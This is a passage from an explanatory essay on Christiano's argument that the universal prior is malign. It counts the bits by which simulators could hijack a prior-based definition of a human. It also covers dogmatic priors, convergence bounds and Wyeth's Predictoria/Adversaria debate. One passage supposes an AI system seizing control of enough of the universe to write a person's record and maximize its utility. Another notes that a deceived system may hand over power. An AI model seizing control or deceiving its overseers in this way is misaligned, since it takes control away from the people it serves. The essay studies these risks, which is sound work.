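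*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a reply in which Wei Dai described simulators who wouldn't need to guess the rule. They would live in a universe with the same laws as ours and build a trillion physical replicas of the planet, with hidden machines to change events at the critical moment. A rule that could read the person on the real planet could also read the person on a replica. If each replica took about as many bits to locate as the original, a trillion of them would give the simulators an advantage of about 40 bits. Wyeth denies that running a trillion simulations gives a civilisation a trillion times the weight it would get from running one. The full factor does require the addresses to be equally short, and a trillion replicas can't all be next to the same easily described object.

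### When to start reading

The simulators also need time to develop, learn their physics and study possible targets, so the program has to start reading late. One reader of the argument thought specifying a late enough start would take a huge number of bits, and Wyeth credits Abram Demski with a similar concern.

Xu points out that the program can use a step number that is easy to describe, whereas an arbitrary one near 10^1000 would take about 3,322 bits. If the step number is a power of two, the program only has to specify the exponent, and choosing an exponent below 256 takes 8 bits. That is fewer than the 59 bits a physics hypothesis needs for the start of the record.

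The disadvantage is that powers of two are far apart. If a program for a universe like ours counts in Planck times, the next power of two comes when the universe is about 22 billion years old, some eight billion years from now. If the last stars burn out after a hundred trillion years, only 13 powers of two come before then. A civilisation would have to survive until one of these moments and have its message ready at exactly that step.

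### A trigger sequence

The reader who raised the problem also suggested a solution. The program could watch one place and start reading only after a particular short sequence appears there. The civilisation could then think for as long as it liked before producing the sequence.

This program needs the address of the place, an instruction to wait and the trigger sequence itself. The sequence has to be long enough that it is unlikely to appear by chance first. If the place shows one random bit per second, a given sequence of k bits appears by chance about once in 2^k seconds. The universe is about 2^59 seconds old, so a 59-bit trigger would probably have appeared already. Reducing the chance of a false start to one in a thousand takes 10 more bits, or 69 in total. If the place shows a new bit every Planck time, the trigger needs about 212 bits for the same margin.

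At a noisy place, a random trigger takes slightly more bits than stating the time directly. It saves bits only if the place is normally quiet. If a cell stayed blank unless someone interfered with it, ten 1s in a row might be enough to mark the time. Christiano imagined a similar case, in which a civilisation uses enormous amounts of energy to make one feature of its physics show a simple sequence that would never have occurred naturally.

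| How the program knows when to start | Bits for the time or trigger | Who chooses the moment |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary second in 13.8 billion years | 59 | The program |
| An arbitrary step near 10^1000 | 3,322 | The program |
| A power of two with an exponent below 256 | 8 | The program |
| Random trigger, one noisy bit per second | 69 | The civilisation |
| Random trigger, one noisy bit per Planck time | 212 | The civilisation |
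| Ten-bit trigger at a quiet place | 10 | The civilisation |

The simulation hypothesis would still be shorter than the physics hypothesis even with the 212-bit trigger. Adding the 60 bits for the output channel makes c equal to 272. With s = 40, the simulation hypothesis takes 312 bits in addition to the laws, which is 88 fewer than the physics hypothesis takes.

### Why simulators would spend resources on this

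Christiano imagined a civilisation that discovers that a Turing machine with only 22 states can run its entire physics. Perhaps one civilisation in a million uses anything like Turing machines to define a universal prior, and this one has no other reason to find them special. It takes the discovery as a clue that it may exist inside somebody's calculation, and it spends a tiny fraction of its resources on trying to influence whoever is doing the calculation, without ever finding out whether this works. Christiano said that his main uncertainty about the broader question was whether any sophisticated civilisation would want to do this.

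Xu argues that studying how others use the prior takes a fairly fixed amount of computing power, which a civilisation can spread over many universes. Wyeth notes that the simulators also have to care a great deal about universes they can never physically affect, and suspects that this may be a philosophical mistake.

However, few civilisations need to try. A lead of 300 bits would disappear only if fewer than one in 10^90 tried. The physics hypothesis therefore requires a reason not to try that would persuade practically every civilisation.

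One possible reason, which Xu discusses, is that if everyone who understands the danger refuses to use the universal prior, simulators have nobody to influence and won't waste resources on it. The critic who raised the uncomputability objection added that civilisations which reason alike might all refrain from manipulation, since any that chose to manipulate would expect the others to do the same. But Xu points out that this reasoning fails if some users don't see the danger, or if a civilisation has so much computing power that it starts using a close approximation as soon as it discovers the prior. Christiano published his definition even though he knew about the danger.

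The AI system itself would have a motive, because it aims to maximize U, and U depends on what short programs print after the record. If the system gained control of enough of our universe, it could build an output channel, write the person's record there and follow it with the responses that give the highest U. It would then be a simulator later in our own universe that already had the record.

### Rivals and agreements

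Xu gives a reason to doubt that simulators with different aims would often cancel out each other's influence. A program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so simulators in one especially simple universe may have most of the influence over any given decision, and many of their potential rivals may care about other decisions.

Christiano expects the remaining rivals to bargain early in their history, because competing for influence wastes resources. Holding back loses them only a few bits, so they could use just enough resources to keep the physics hypothesis negligible and divide the influence among themselves.

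Wyeth is less sure that they could reach an agreement. They can't communicate, so each has to work out what the others would accept, and none of them can compute the universal prior to see how much weight the others have. He adds that they might push in the same direction even without an agreement if their values overlap.

If the simulators fail to agree, H's response is harder to predict, but the person gains very little because the physics hypothesis still has only its small share. Competition would help the person only if it led nearly all of the simulators to give up, and each one that gave up would give the others more reason to continue.

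### Matolcsi's version

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) avoids most of these difficulties by leaving out the universal prior. In its scenario, humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent system that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. People ask it whether their president will approve, ten years later, of going to war with a neighbouring alien civilisation or of giving in to its territorial demands. War is the better choice on ordinary evidence. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so it is probably in a simulation. It also estimates that the simulators' values are closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. It therefore recommends giving in, because it expects the simulators to show it an approving president if it does.

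Matolcsi gives two explanations of what went wrong. The first is that the simulations that need the least computation contain only the Oracle, so the Oracle has more reason than the people it advises to believe it is in one. The second, which he considers more important, is that people asked for a probability when they cared about expected value. A decision in the real universe affects far more than the same decision in a small simulation, so it should count for more even if simulations are much more common.

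The universal prior is needed only when the universe is infinite and counting simulations no longer makes sense. Description length then replaces the count, and a single simulation can outweigh reality if its location takes few bits to specify. Matolcsi regards the dispute over uncomputability as basically irrelevant. The simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations, and the Oracle only needs to make reasonable guesses about them.

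This is convincing for an Oracle but only partly applies to the definition of H. The definition gives a simulation weight only if a short program can read its output, so running more simulations helps only if they are easy to locate. Simulators still need either a good output channel or very many replicas like Wei Dai's. Matolcsi's remedy doesn't apply, because the definition's weights depend on program length, not on how much is at stake.

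Wyeth returned to the original version of the argument in April 2025. He listed what it requires of the simulators and found no obvious logical flaw, but guessed that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice". By malign he means that agents inside the prior could use it to attack whoever relies on it. He guessed this partly because any real system would have to use an approximation, and the argument may not apply to approximations. This is somewhat reassuring about systems that make predictions, but less so about a definition that refers to the exact prior.

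## How the count depends on the machine and the reading rule

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, but figures such as 336 bits for an address or 60 bits for an output channel do not specify a machine. The count also depends on the rule that turns physical states into data, which can take many forms. A different machine or rule could change the count by more than the 300 bits that separated the two hypotheses in the worked example.

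### The invariance theorem

Suppose U and V are two universal machines. Since V is universal, it can run an interpreter, which is a program that makes V behave like U. Put this interpreter in front of any program for U, and the result is a program for V with the same output. If the interpreter has a bits, then for every string x

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + a,

where K_U and K_V are the description lengths on the two machines. An interpreter in the other direction, with b bits, gives K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + b. The two description lengths of a string therefore never differ by more than the larger of a and b, and neither number depends on the string. This result is the invariance theorem.

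For most purposes, the choice of machine doesn't matter, because it changes description lengths by at most a fixed constant. Müller (2024) explains in *Algorithmic idealism* that specialists usually care how description lengths grow or compare, not about their exact values, so they can ignore the constant. For prediction, Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a change of machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, which hardly matters over a long sequence.

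The definition of a person depends on the difference between two lengths, and that difference doesn't grow with the record. Suppose the simulation hypothesis is D bits shorter on U. On V, the physics hypothesis could be up to b bits shorter than it was on U, and the simulation hypothesis up to a bits longer. The theorem guarantees only that the simulation hypothesis is still shorter by at least

D − (a + b).

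A lead of 300 bits is certain to survive a change of machine only if the two interpreters together take fewer than 300 bits, which is less than 38 characters. An interpreter for one ordinary programming language, written in another, usually takes thousands of lines.

That is the worst case, and real differences are probably smaller. If the simulator is in our own universe, both programs run the same laws, so a machine with a clumsy notation for physics lengthens both by the same amount. The comparison then depends on the machine mainly through L, the bits for the location and the reading rule, and c, the bits for the output channel. Two machines designed without people or simulators in mind might agree closely on L − c, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

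### Two rigged machines

One can easily build a machine that gives either answer. In the worked example, the physics hypothesis takes P + 400 bits on an ordinary machine U, and the simulation hypothesis takes P + 100. A second machine, A, reads the first bit of its input. If the bit is 1, A runs the rest of the input as U would. If it is 0, A runs the rest as a program for a universe, then applies a built-in routine that finds this person and reads their data. A is universal because it can run everything that U can, using one extra bit.

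On machine A, "read this person's brain" is a one-bit instruction. The physics hypothesis takes P + 1 bits and the simulation hypothesis takes P + 101, so the odds are now about 10^30 to 1 in favour of physics.

Machine B has the same design, but its built-in routine reads the simulator's output channel. Selecting this person still takes 40 bits under the simulation hypothesis.

| Machine | Physics hypothesis | Simulation hypothesis | Shorter hypothesis |
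|---|---|---|---|
| U, ordinary | P + 400 | P + 100 | Simulation, by 300 bits |
| A, reads the person | P + 1 | P + 101 | Physics, by 100 bits |
| B, reads the channel | P + 401 | P + 41 | Simulation, by 360 bits |

Both machines look contrived, and one way to explain why is to compare interpreter lengths. Running U on A takes one bit, but running A on U takes about 400, because the interpreter has to contain the whole routine for finding and reading the person. One could therefore require an acceptable machine to have short interpreters in both directions. But someone still has to choose the machine to test against, and U would fail if that machine were A. Leike and Hutter consider this test and find that it only moves the problem to that choice.

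In 2010, Müller imagined machines simulating one another at random, with short interpreters more likely than long ones. If this process settled into a stable distribution, it would show which machines are natural, but Müller found that no such distribution exists.

### What a hostile machine does to an agent

Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Hutter that uses a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Their main tool is a lemma about mixing. If you scale down all the weights in any universal prior by the same fraction and give the freed weight to any one environment, the result is still a universal prior. Machine A is an example, since it moves half the weight to programs that use the built-in routine.

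With this lemma they build what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy, however foolish, and define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. If this environment gets about 99 percent of the weight and rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that deviates can expect less than 0.01, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. For example, if the task is to predict bits and the policy gets only every third one right, AIXI does too, which is worse than guessing. The construction fails only if the agent cares about nothing beyond the next reward.

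This agent never corrects itself through experience because, while it obeys, the threatening environment and the normal one predict exactly the same observations. Their relative weights therefore stay the same as in the prior. For the same reason, the record doesn't change the relative weights of the simulation and physics hypotheses. AIXI could at least improve if its designers made it explore, but the definition of H, the person at the terminal, doesn't allow a similar fix.

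Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, which makes an agent with a finite lifetime indifferent between its actions. Each program starts with a string of random bits, one for each step of the agent's life, and the machine uses them to scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all the scramblings, every action has the same expected result. Leike and Hutter consider both machines unnatural. They also show that, for a suitable machine, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can on a standard measure of intelligence that averages rewards over all computable environments.

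### A human brain as the machine

One suggestion in an online discussion was that the reference machine could be a human brain. A simulated human in an empty room with an endless notebook would take instructions in English as input and write down a prediction of somebody's sensory data. On this machine, the claim that a neighbour is a witch and caused everything would be a very short hypothesis.

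This is a legitimate universal machine, provided the human lives forever and follows instructions without mistakes. The input can contain an ordinary Python program and a request to work through it by hand, so no hypothesis is much longer than it would be in Python. The witch hypothesis also gains less than it seems to, because a hypothesis has to reproduce the data in detail, and "she did it" specifies almost nothing about what a camera recorded on a walk through a building.

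A more serious objection is that a brain already contains much knowledge about the world gained from evidence, while a prior is supposed to represent the state before any evidence. One participant argued that if you build your favourite hypotheses into a machine, you will get them back out, but only because you chose that machine. He suggested starting with any machine, moving to the machine that it describes most briefly, and repeating this until the choice settles. He then withdrew the idea because a machine can be designed to give itself the shortest description. A simple textbook machine looks safer, though nobody in the discussion could prove that it is unbiased.

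For Christiano's purpose, the ideal machine would be the recorded person's own brain, because an instruction to answer as usual would then describe H almost completely. But the definition has to specify the machine exactly, and it was meant to provide an exact specification of the person's brain in the first place. Machine A has the same drawback, because its built-in routine already contains the person's location and a way to read their data. Someone who had that routine could use it directly, without the universal prior.

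### What the rule has to read

The worked example left only 64 bits for the reading rule, and a realistic rule is probably longer. Each extra bit adds to the simulator's advantage, unless the output channel also needs that bit. The rule's length depends on the kind of record it has to reproduce.

A camera file is probably the easiest case for the reading rule. The camera has already recorded the light in a row of physical cells, each in one of two states. The rule must specify which physical quantity to measure, what level counts as a 1, and the order in which to read the cells. It doesn't need to describe lenses or image formats, because the simulated universe already contains the camera.

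A program can read a brain scan from the scanner's file, using much the same rule as for a camera file, or it can read the brain itself and compute what the scanner would have measured. The second method needs a model of the scanner, including its resolution and errors, so reading the file probably takes a much shorter program. But a program that reads the file tracks the disk where the file is stored rather than the person. To get a response to a new stimulus, it has to change what the person in the scanner sees and wait for the scanner to save the result. If somebody in the simulated laboratory turns the scanner off, the program outputs whatever the disk contains next.

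To output a full neural state, the rule has to define a neuron in terms of particles, specify when a neuron is active, and put all 86 billion neurons in order. A cruder rule could output the position of every particle in a box around the head. That rule might be short, but most of its output would be thermal noise, which any hypothesis would have to specify bit by bit.

A stream of experience is the hardest record of all, because nobody agrees on how to write experience down as bits. Christiano's definition avoids this difficulty, since its data are measurements. (Vanessa Kosoy's physicalist alternative does without reading rules, but every hypothesis considered so far needs one.)

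### The world and the claw

UDASSA is the theory that observers are more probable if they take fewer bits to locate. It can't avoid the difficulty because it is about experience. The theory assumes a program with two parts, which one critic compares to a world and an arcade machine's claw that reaches into it.

The critic doubts that the two parts are separate strings of bits, and isn't sure that the shortest program builds a world at all. People may think of a world and a claw only because that method comes to mind first, but the universal prior includes every computable method.

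Even if the shortest program has this form, nobody knows which claw is the shortest, and the results depend heavily on it. Suppose someone wakes up twice, in room 1 and in room 2, without remembering the other waking, and cares only about the present one. The claw finds a waking by its room number in binary, on a machine where each extra digit divides the weight by three. Room 1 has one digit and room 2 has two (10 in binary), so the probability of being in room 1 is 75 percent. A bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 then seems to be worth $5 on average, but anyone who accepts it at both wakings loses $40 in total. If the rooms were numbered 0 and 1 instead, the probabilities would be equal and the same bet would seem to lose $20 on average.

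The critic also asks why, if UDASSA is right, we aren't quarks. A claw that uses only the terms of physics should be much shorter than one that contains the idea of an observer, yet it would almost never land on human experience. The definition of a person answers this objection, since a program counts only if it prints the record. But this answer helps the simulators, because the shortest claws point to places where no person's data would ordinarily be, and a simulator can put the data there.

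Uncertainty about the claw therefore affects both hypotheses. An unexpectedly short way to reach a person would lower L, and one to reach something a civilisation can control would lower c. Such surprises seem more likely to lower c than L, because a civilisation can choose among many targets and the person is only one.

### Physics, bridge and pointer

*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* divides the program into three parts and uses the division to argue about consciousness. SI is Solomonoff induction, or prediction with the universal prior. Computationalism is the view that what it is like to be a brain depends only on the computations the brain performs. A perfect digital simulation of a brain would then have the same experiences. The opposing view, which the post calls physicalist, identifies experience with a fairly simple physical phenomenon, such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic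 field. The post reconstructs an argument from a talk by a blogger called cube_flipper, which has five premises:

1. Solomonoff induction is a good standard for what to believe.
2. To predict observations, we should use a model with three parts: the physics of the world, a "phenomenal bridge" that says what any region of space and time experiences, and a pointer to one region.
3. Computationalist bridges are more complex than physicalist ones.
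4. Physicalist bridges fit the data of experience at least as well.
5. Our theory of consciousness should be the same as our theory of bridges.

If all five premises are true, we should prefer physicalist theories. The third premise is the most doubtful. The argument for it is that a computationalist bridge has to interpret physical states as computations, often through several layers. A computer's electrical components form logic gates, the gates run machine code, and the machine code runs programs in other languages. Computationalism treats experience as the same however many layers there are, but each layer takes bits to describe.

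The post's author rejects this premise. Their intuition is that a short general theory could specify when a physical system performs a given computation, and so cover all the layers at once. The author admits that nobody has found such a theory, and that the right definition might not be computable, in which case no program could contain it. A commenter argued that if a person kept moving to new kinds of hardware, a physicalist bridge would need a new piece for each kind. The author replied that a physicalist would expect the person's experience to change with the hardware.

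The argument's conclusion also does not follow from the prior alone. The universal prior favours the shortest program for one observer's data, and that program only needs a rule that works for that observer. If the observer is human, the rule never has to interpret a computer. The requirement that a general theory of consciousness cover both brains and computers comes from the fifth premise, not from the prior. The result also depends on how experience is encoded as bits. An encoding that includes details of the electromagnetic field favours the physicalist bridge, but one that includes only what the person could report may not.

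In the count for a person, the third premise would point in the same direction as Leuenberger's result for the philosopher and the copy. Neither applies to a simulator who prepares the data to be read.

### Observers without a location

Müller's theory, algorithmic idealism, starts from the observer and leaves out both the world and the pointer. Its basic objects are "self states", patterns that contain everything about an observer at one moment. If an observer is in state x now, the probability of each possible next state is whatever a universal method of induction would predict from x. The observer is the pattern and has no location, so if the same pattern occurs in a hundred brains, the question of which brain they are has no answer.

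In the bit model, the simplest version of Müller's theory, a state is a finite string and each step adds one bit. The probability that the next bit is b is M(b | x), the universal prior's prediction after the string x. Müller counts only the predictions that hold on every universal machine, rather than choosing a reference machine.

He then derives the appearance of a world. Let μ be any computable rule that assigns probabilities to sequences of bits. With probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), the predictions of M eventually agree with those of μ. When this happens, an observer can act as if they lived in a world that produces their observations according to μ. Worlds with short descriptions have the highest guaranteed probability, so observers shouldn't be surprised to find simple laws.

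K(μ) still includes the bits needed to locate the observer. Müller notes that the observer's place in the world has to be simple too, because a program that generates μ has to specify it. If the laws take P bits and the location and reading rule together take 400, a program for μ takes about P + 400 bits, as in a physics hypothesis. The theory's account of what an observer is doesn't use the pointer, but the description of what the observer sees still includes it.

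The theory has unusual consequences for simulated observers. Müller imagines a computer that simulates a being called Charlie, whose owner places a giant pink rabbit next to Charlie's house. The simulated figure will probably be surprised, but Charlie's own next experiences depend on her state, and induction from that state predicts no rabbit. According to Müller, she probably continues in a world without one, and the figure on the screen becomes a "probabilistic changeling" with a different future. Under the theory, shutting down the computer doesn't end her experiences. An updated version of the paper, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), applies the theory to a dying patient who asks whether he will wake up in a simulation. The answer is a probability that depends on the structure of his self and of the simulation.

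In this theory, the number of simulations doesn't affect what an observer should expect to happen next. Müller considers two possible futures, one in which life goes on as usual and one in which a laughing creature replaces the Moon and announces that it created the simulation. He expects the first because induction predicts it. If a simulation is isolated from the outside, he sees no real difference between being in it and being in the world it simulates.

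A simulator who changes H's responses after the record does to H what the owner of the desk computer does to Charlie. Müller calls the contribution of an outer world that simulates an inner one "unimaginably tiny". This is plausible for a computer on a desk, since a program that runs the outer world also has to locate the desk. But he doesn't count the bits for simulators who deliberately build an easy output channel. Their programs contribute to M(b | x) according to length, as they do in Christiano's definition. If those programs are shorter than the physics hypothesis, the simulators' continuation is the probable one under Müller's rule.

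His requirement that predictions hold on every machine rules out both this conclusion and its opposite. For the same record, machine A gives more weight to physics and machine B gives more weight to simulation, so the bit model makes no prediction about H's first response at the terminal. The same is true of any single bit after a finite string, because Leike and Hutter's lemma shows that, for either choice of next bit, some universal prior gives nearly all its weight to a program that prints the string and then that bit. Müller's theorem about the appearance of a world holds on every machine because it concerns the long run, whereas H's response comes immediately after a finite record.

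## Why more data about the human may not decide it

If a million-bit record leaves open whether H's responses come from the person or from a simulator, a billion-bit record may leave it open too. The extra data eliminate many bad programs, but not those in which a simulator copies the person faithfully.

### What extra data eliminate

In the worked example, the physics hypothesis takes P + 400 bits and the simulation hypothesis takes P + 100, where P is the number of bits for the laws of our universe. Suppose there is also a careless simulator, whose program is 50 bits shorter than the simulation hypothesis but gives each recorded bit a probability of only 99.9 percent. Each recorded bit then adds −log₂ 0.999, or about 0.00144 bits, to this program's total, so its 50-bit advantage is gone after about 35,000 bits of data.

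After a million bits of data, the definition requires H to answer a yes-or-no question that nobody asked the person. The person would say no, but both simulators prefer yes.

| Hypothesis | Program | Unpredicted bits in the record | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | P + 400 | 0 | P + 400 | No |
| Faithful simulator | P + 100 | 0 | P + 100 | Yes |
| Careless simulator | P + 50 | 1,443 | P + 1,493 | Yes |

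The careless simulator no longer matters, but the physics hypothesis and the faithful simulator have printed the same million bits. The odds between them are still 2^300 to 1, exactly as they were before the first bit, so the universal prior gives "no" a probability of about 5 × 10^(−91). With a billion bits, the careless simulator would be 1.4 million bits behind and the other two totals would be the same as now. (Noise that no hypothesis can predict would add equally to all three.)

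A long record does protect the definition against a simulator in another universe who lacks the computing power to work out the person's exact history.

### Solomonoff's convergence bound

The universal prior has a reputation for finding the truth if it gets enough data, and the reputation rests on a theorem. Suppose the data are binary and a computable rule μ gives the true probability of each bit. Then

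Σ E[(M(1 | x_<t) − μ(1 | x_<t))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ), summed over all times t,

where x_<t is the data before bit t and E is the average over all the data that μ could produce. In words, the total expected squared error of the prior's predictions is at most the description length of the true distribution times about 0.35. Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, gives the bound in this form, up to an additive constant. Solomonoff proved it in 1978, fourteen years after he published his theory, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls it the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

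The proof starts from the fact that M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x), so the natural logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) never exceeds K(μ) ln 2, however long x is. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit, and each term is at least twice the expected squared error on that bit. The total expected squared error is therefore at most (K(μ) ln 2)/2.

If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347. Each prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to this total, so on average at most about 35,000 predictions can be that far off, even if the data never end.

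A successful deception fits within this limit. Suppose the data are deterministic, the true program takes 1,000 bits, and the program for a simulator that has been faithful so far takes 700. The simulator's program dominates while both fit the data, so the prior gives the whole record a probability of about 2^(−700), a loss of 700 bits. The simulator then lies about the next bit. The prior gives the true bit a probability of 2^(−300), which adds a loss of 300 bits, and its predictions are nearly perfect from then on. The total loss is 1,000 bits, the maximum the theory allows, and the lie adds only about 1 to the total squared error, which the theory limits to 347.

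Two commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed about this. One preferred a computable version of the prior, restricted to programs below a fixed length and running time, and argued from its error bound that it would predict sensibly. The other replied that agents inside a program also predict very well on average, so they stay well within the bound and can choose when to make a false prediction. The count of 700 plus 300 bits supports this reply. He offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of why the bound should exclude such agents.

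### No guarantee for the next bit

The bound limits a total, and a definition needs one particular answer to be right. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, writes that after a fixed number of observations the total bounds give "no guarantee on the next instance". The only general bound he could derive for a single step is weak. Up to constant factors, the probability that the prior gives to a wrong nth bit lies between

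2^(−K(n)) and 2^(2Km − K(n)),

where Km is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with the true data up to that bit.

For a sequence of 1s, Km is only a few bits, so both limits are close to 2^(−K(n)) and a 0 soon becomes improbable. For a person's record, Km is about 16,000 bits if Hutter's conjecture about the laws of physics is right. The upper limit is then about 2^32,000, which excludes nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

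The lower limit has an odd consequence that Hutter calls "magic numbers". A program can print the true sequence up to bit n and then depart from it, using about K(n) extra bits to specify n. The prior therefore gives a departure more probability when n has a short description. If the sun has risen every day so far, doomsday is more probable on day 2^20 than on a typical day near it. Hutter doesn't find this completely absurd, since people expected computer failures on 1 January 2000 for a similar reason.

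Even if no universe contained a simulator, the prior would give some weight to programs in which H stops behaving like the person when the record ends. For a record of about a million bits, this weight is roughly a millionth or less, unless the record's length has a short description. Anyone writing such a definition could choose a length with no short description to keep the weight of these programs low. This wouldn't hinder simulators, because their program doesn't have to contain the length.

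### Questions without answers

In repeated prediction, the person's "no" would arrive next and eliminate the faithful simulator's program, so the prior would have made only one bad mistake. (One mistake can still be expensive, because the bound counts errors without regard to what they cost. A commenter on Wyeth's post noted that the deceived system may already have done something irreversible, such as handing over power.)

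H answers questions that the person never hears, so a simulator can give any answer without reducing its weight. It would be worse if the definition added each of H's answers to the record before the next question, because the simulator's "yes" would then count as data and eliminate the physics hypothesis.

A defender of the definition could cite a stronger theorem, but it does not rule out a simulator who lies only when H sits at a terminal with unlimited computing power. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) reports that the prior's predictions converge to the truth even for infinitely many future bits at once. It seems, then, that with a long enough record the prior should predict the person's whole future correctly without further feedback. However, the theorem concerns the true continuation of the observed sequence, in which the person carries on with an ordinary life.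 The simulator makes no false prediction about that life, so even an infinite record of it would leave the simulator's weight unchanged.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has a precise counterpart to this problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent with a suitable learning rule eventually estimates correctly how much reward its own policy will bring. But the agent need not learn the value of actions it never takes, so it may wrongly believe that another policy is worse, avoid it, and never discover the mistake. *Exploration Potential* (2016) adds that even when the reward estimates converge to the truth, the agent's model of its environment may not.

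Leike and Hutter make the same observation about AIXI, which could learn more by exploring. Nobody can explore H's situation, because no real person can have an unlimited computer and centuries to think. This also limits what a learner could gain by asking a human for help when its hypotheses conflict.

### Using the record to find the person

A long record does have one further use, which follows from a theorem about future errors. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, consider a sequence that consists of the same complicated image over and over. An image of 512 by 512 pixels in full colour can take 6.3 million bits to describe, so Solomonoff's bound allows millions of errors. Anyone who has seen the image once should expect it again. They prove that after n bits of data x, the remaining loss is at most

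K(μ | x) + K(n),

plus a constant. K(μ | x) is the number of bits needed to describe the true rule for someone who already has the data. After one image it is close to zero.

The proof relies on the prior including programs that print the data by any method and then switch to a rule derived from the data. One such program could read the person's record from the simulator's output channel and stop after n bits. Instead of using the 336-bit address, it would then search the simulated history for a place where the reading rule yields the same n bits, and continue from there.

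Suppose the number n takes 30 bits, the reading rule 64 and the search instructions 50. The 64 comes from the worked example, and the other two figures are guesses. The program then takes P + 244 bits, which is 156 fewer than the physics hypothesis and 144 more than the simulation hypothesis. It outputs the person's own answers and raises the probability of "no" from about 5 × 10^(−91) to about 4 × 10^(−44).

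That is an enormous improvement, but it changes nothing in practice. It needs only a few hundred bits of data, enough for the record to occur in just one place, and a longer record doesn't shorten the program further. To get more weight under the prior, the program would have to be shorter than the simulation hypothesis, which is impossible here because the program contains that hypothesis.

### Predictoria and Adversaria

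In January 2025, Cole Wyeth argued that observations would count against the simulators after all. His essay *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* calls the two universes in Christiano's argument Predictoria and Adversaria. The inhabitants of Predictoria use the universal prior to make predictions, and those of Adversaria try to influence those predictions.

Wyeth reasoned that Adversaria matters to Predictoria only if it might be producing Predictoria's history, so the worry is that Predictoria is in a simulation. He thought that assuming a simulation made a theory longer without explaining any observation. Predictoria would also have to expect some departure from ordinary physics, but different simulators might intervene at different times and in different directions. As time passes without any intervention, a future one looks less likely. Wyeth compared this to Laplace's rule, which gives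 an event that has not occurred in n trials a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next. He concluded that Christiano's argument was weak and would matter less as observations accumulated. He also complained that nobody had proved any of this, and begged people to prove theorems.

Suppose Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each with the same weight as the real planet, and at each important moment intervenes in half of those still running normally. If nothing unusual happens at the first such moment, the predictions from the half trillion simulations with an intervention are false, and those simulations lose their weight. If nothing unusual happens at any of the first 40 moments, about one simulation is left, and the real planet has about half the total weight.

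Wei Dai answered in the comments that the simulators could stop each simulation some time after its intervention and use the computing power for a new one. The new simulation would start from the real Predictoria or from a simulation they had left alone, so it would agree with everything Predictoria has seen so far. On this view, the simulators never run out of such simulations, and their combined weight stays the same relative to the real planet.

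The restart is hard because a program has to print the entire record from the first bit, and a copy that starts in the middle of history has no earlier part to read. The simulators would have to replay everything from the beginning, or the program would have to contain instructions for switching from the untouched simulation to the new one. Replaying is possible with enough time and computing power.

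Wyeth replied in April 2025 that a theory of a simulated Predictoria must also specify the moment of intervention. Fewer than 2,048 moments can have descriptions of ten bits or less, however long history lasts, so moments that are easy to specify become rare, and Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. But he conceded that description lengths grow very slowly. Almost any moment among the first million takes at most about 30 bits, so the fear of Adversaria could affect Predictoria for many years, especially around important decisions.

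This defence does little for the definition of H, which has only one important moment. Anyone who finds the definition can see where the record ends. Simulators who intervene earlier eliminate themselves, so those targeting H have good reason to wait. Even if only one in a million of them waited, the simulation hypothesis would become 20 bits longer and still be 280 bits shorter than the physics hypothesis.

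By then Wyeth had partly changed his mind about the argument as a whole, which he credited mainly to a conversation with Sam Eisenstat at a conference. He now thought the question was roughly whether Adversaria's laws of physics take more bits than a pointer to the people in Predictoria who make decisions. He wasn't sure, but thought the pointer couldn't take many more bits than the laws. Adversaria's laws produce intelligent life throughout its universe, so they make intelligence easy to specify, and intelligence makes the pointer simple. He still held that Adversaria has no drastic advantage at the start and loses weight over time.

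He also added a note to the January essay, saying that the argument was plausible after all, though an unnecessarily complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration. In the comments on his April post, he said this could last because people who obey a simulator's threat never test it, whereas a promise loses credibility when the reward fails to arrive. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Malign Prior Arguments*, was last edited in February 2026 and lists nothing later than Wyeth's April post.

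## Priors and specifications that change the count

Even with a longer record, the simulation hypothesis is still 300 bits shorter than the physics hypothesis. Anyone who wants the definition to pick out the actual person therefore has to change the prior, the definition, or what an AI system does with the result. A physics hypothesis takes P + L bits and a simulation hypothesis takes P' + c + s bits, and the proposals differ in which of these terms they change.

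### A charge for running time

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that the universal prior, which ignores running time, gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His speed prior gives such data less weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse it alongside a variant of their own:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p), summed over the programs p that print x,

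where t(p) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Dividing by t(p) has the same effect as adding log₂ t(p) bits to the program, so each doubling of the running time costs one bit.

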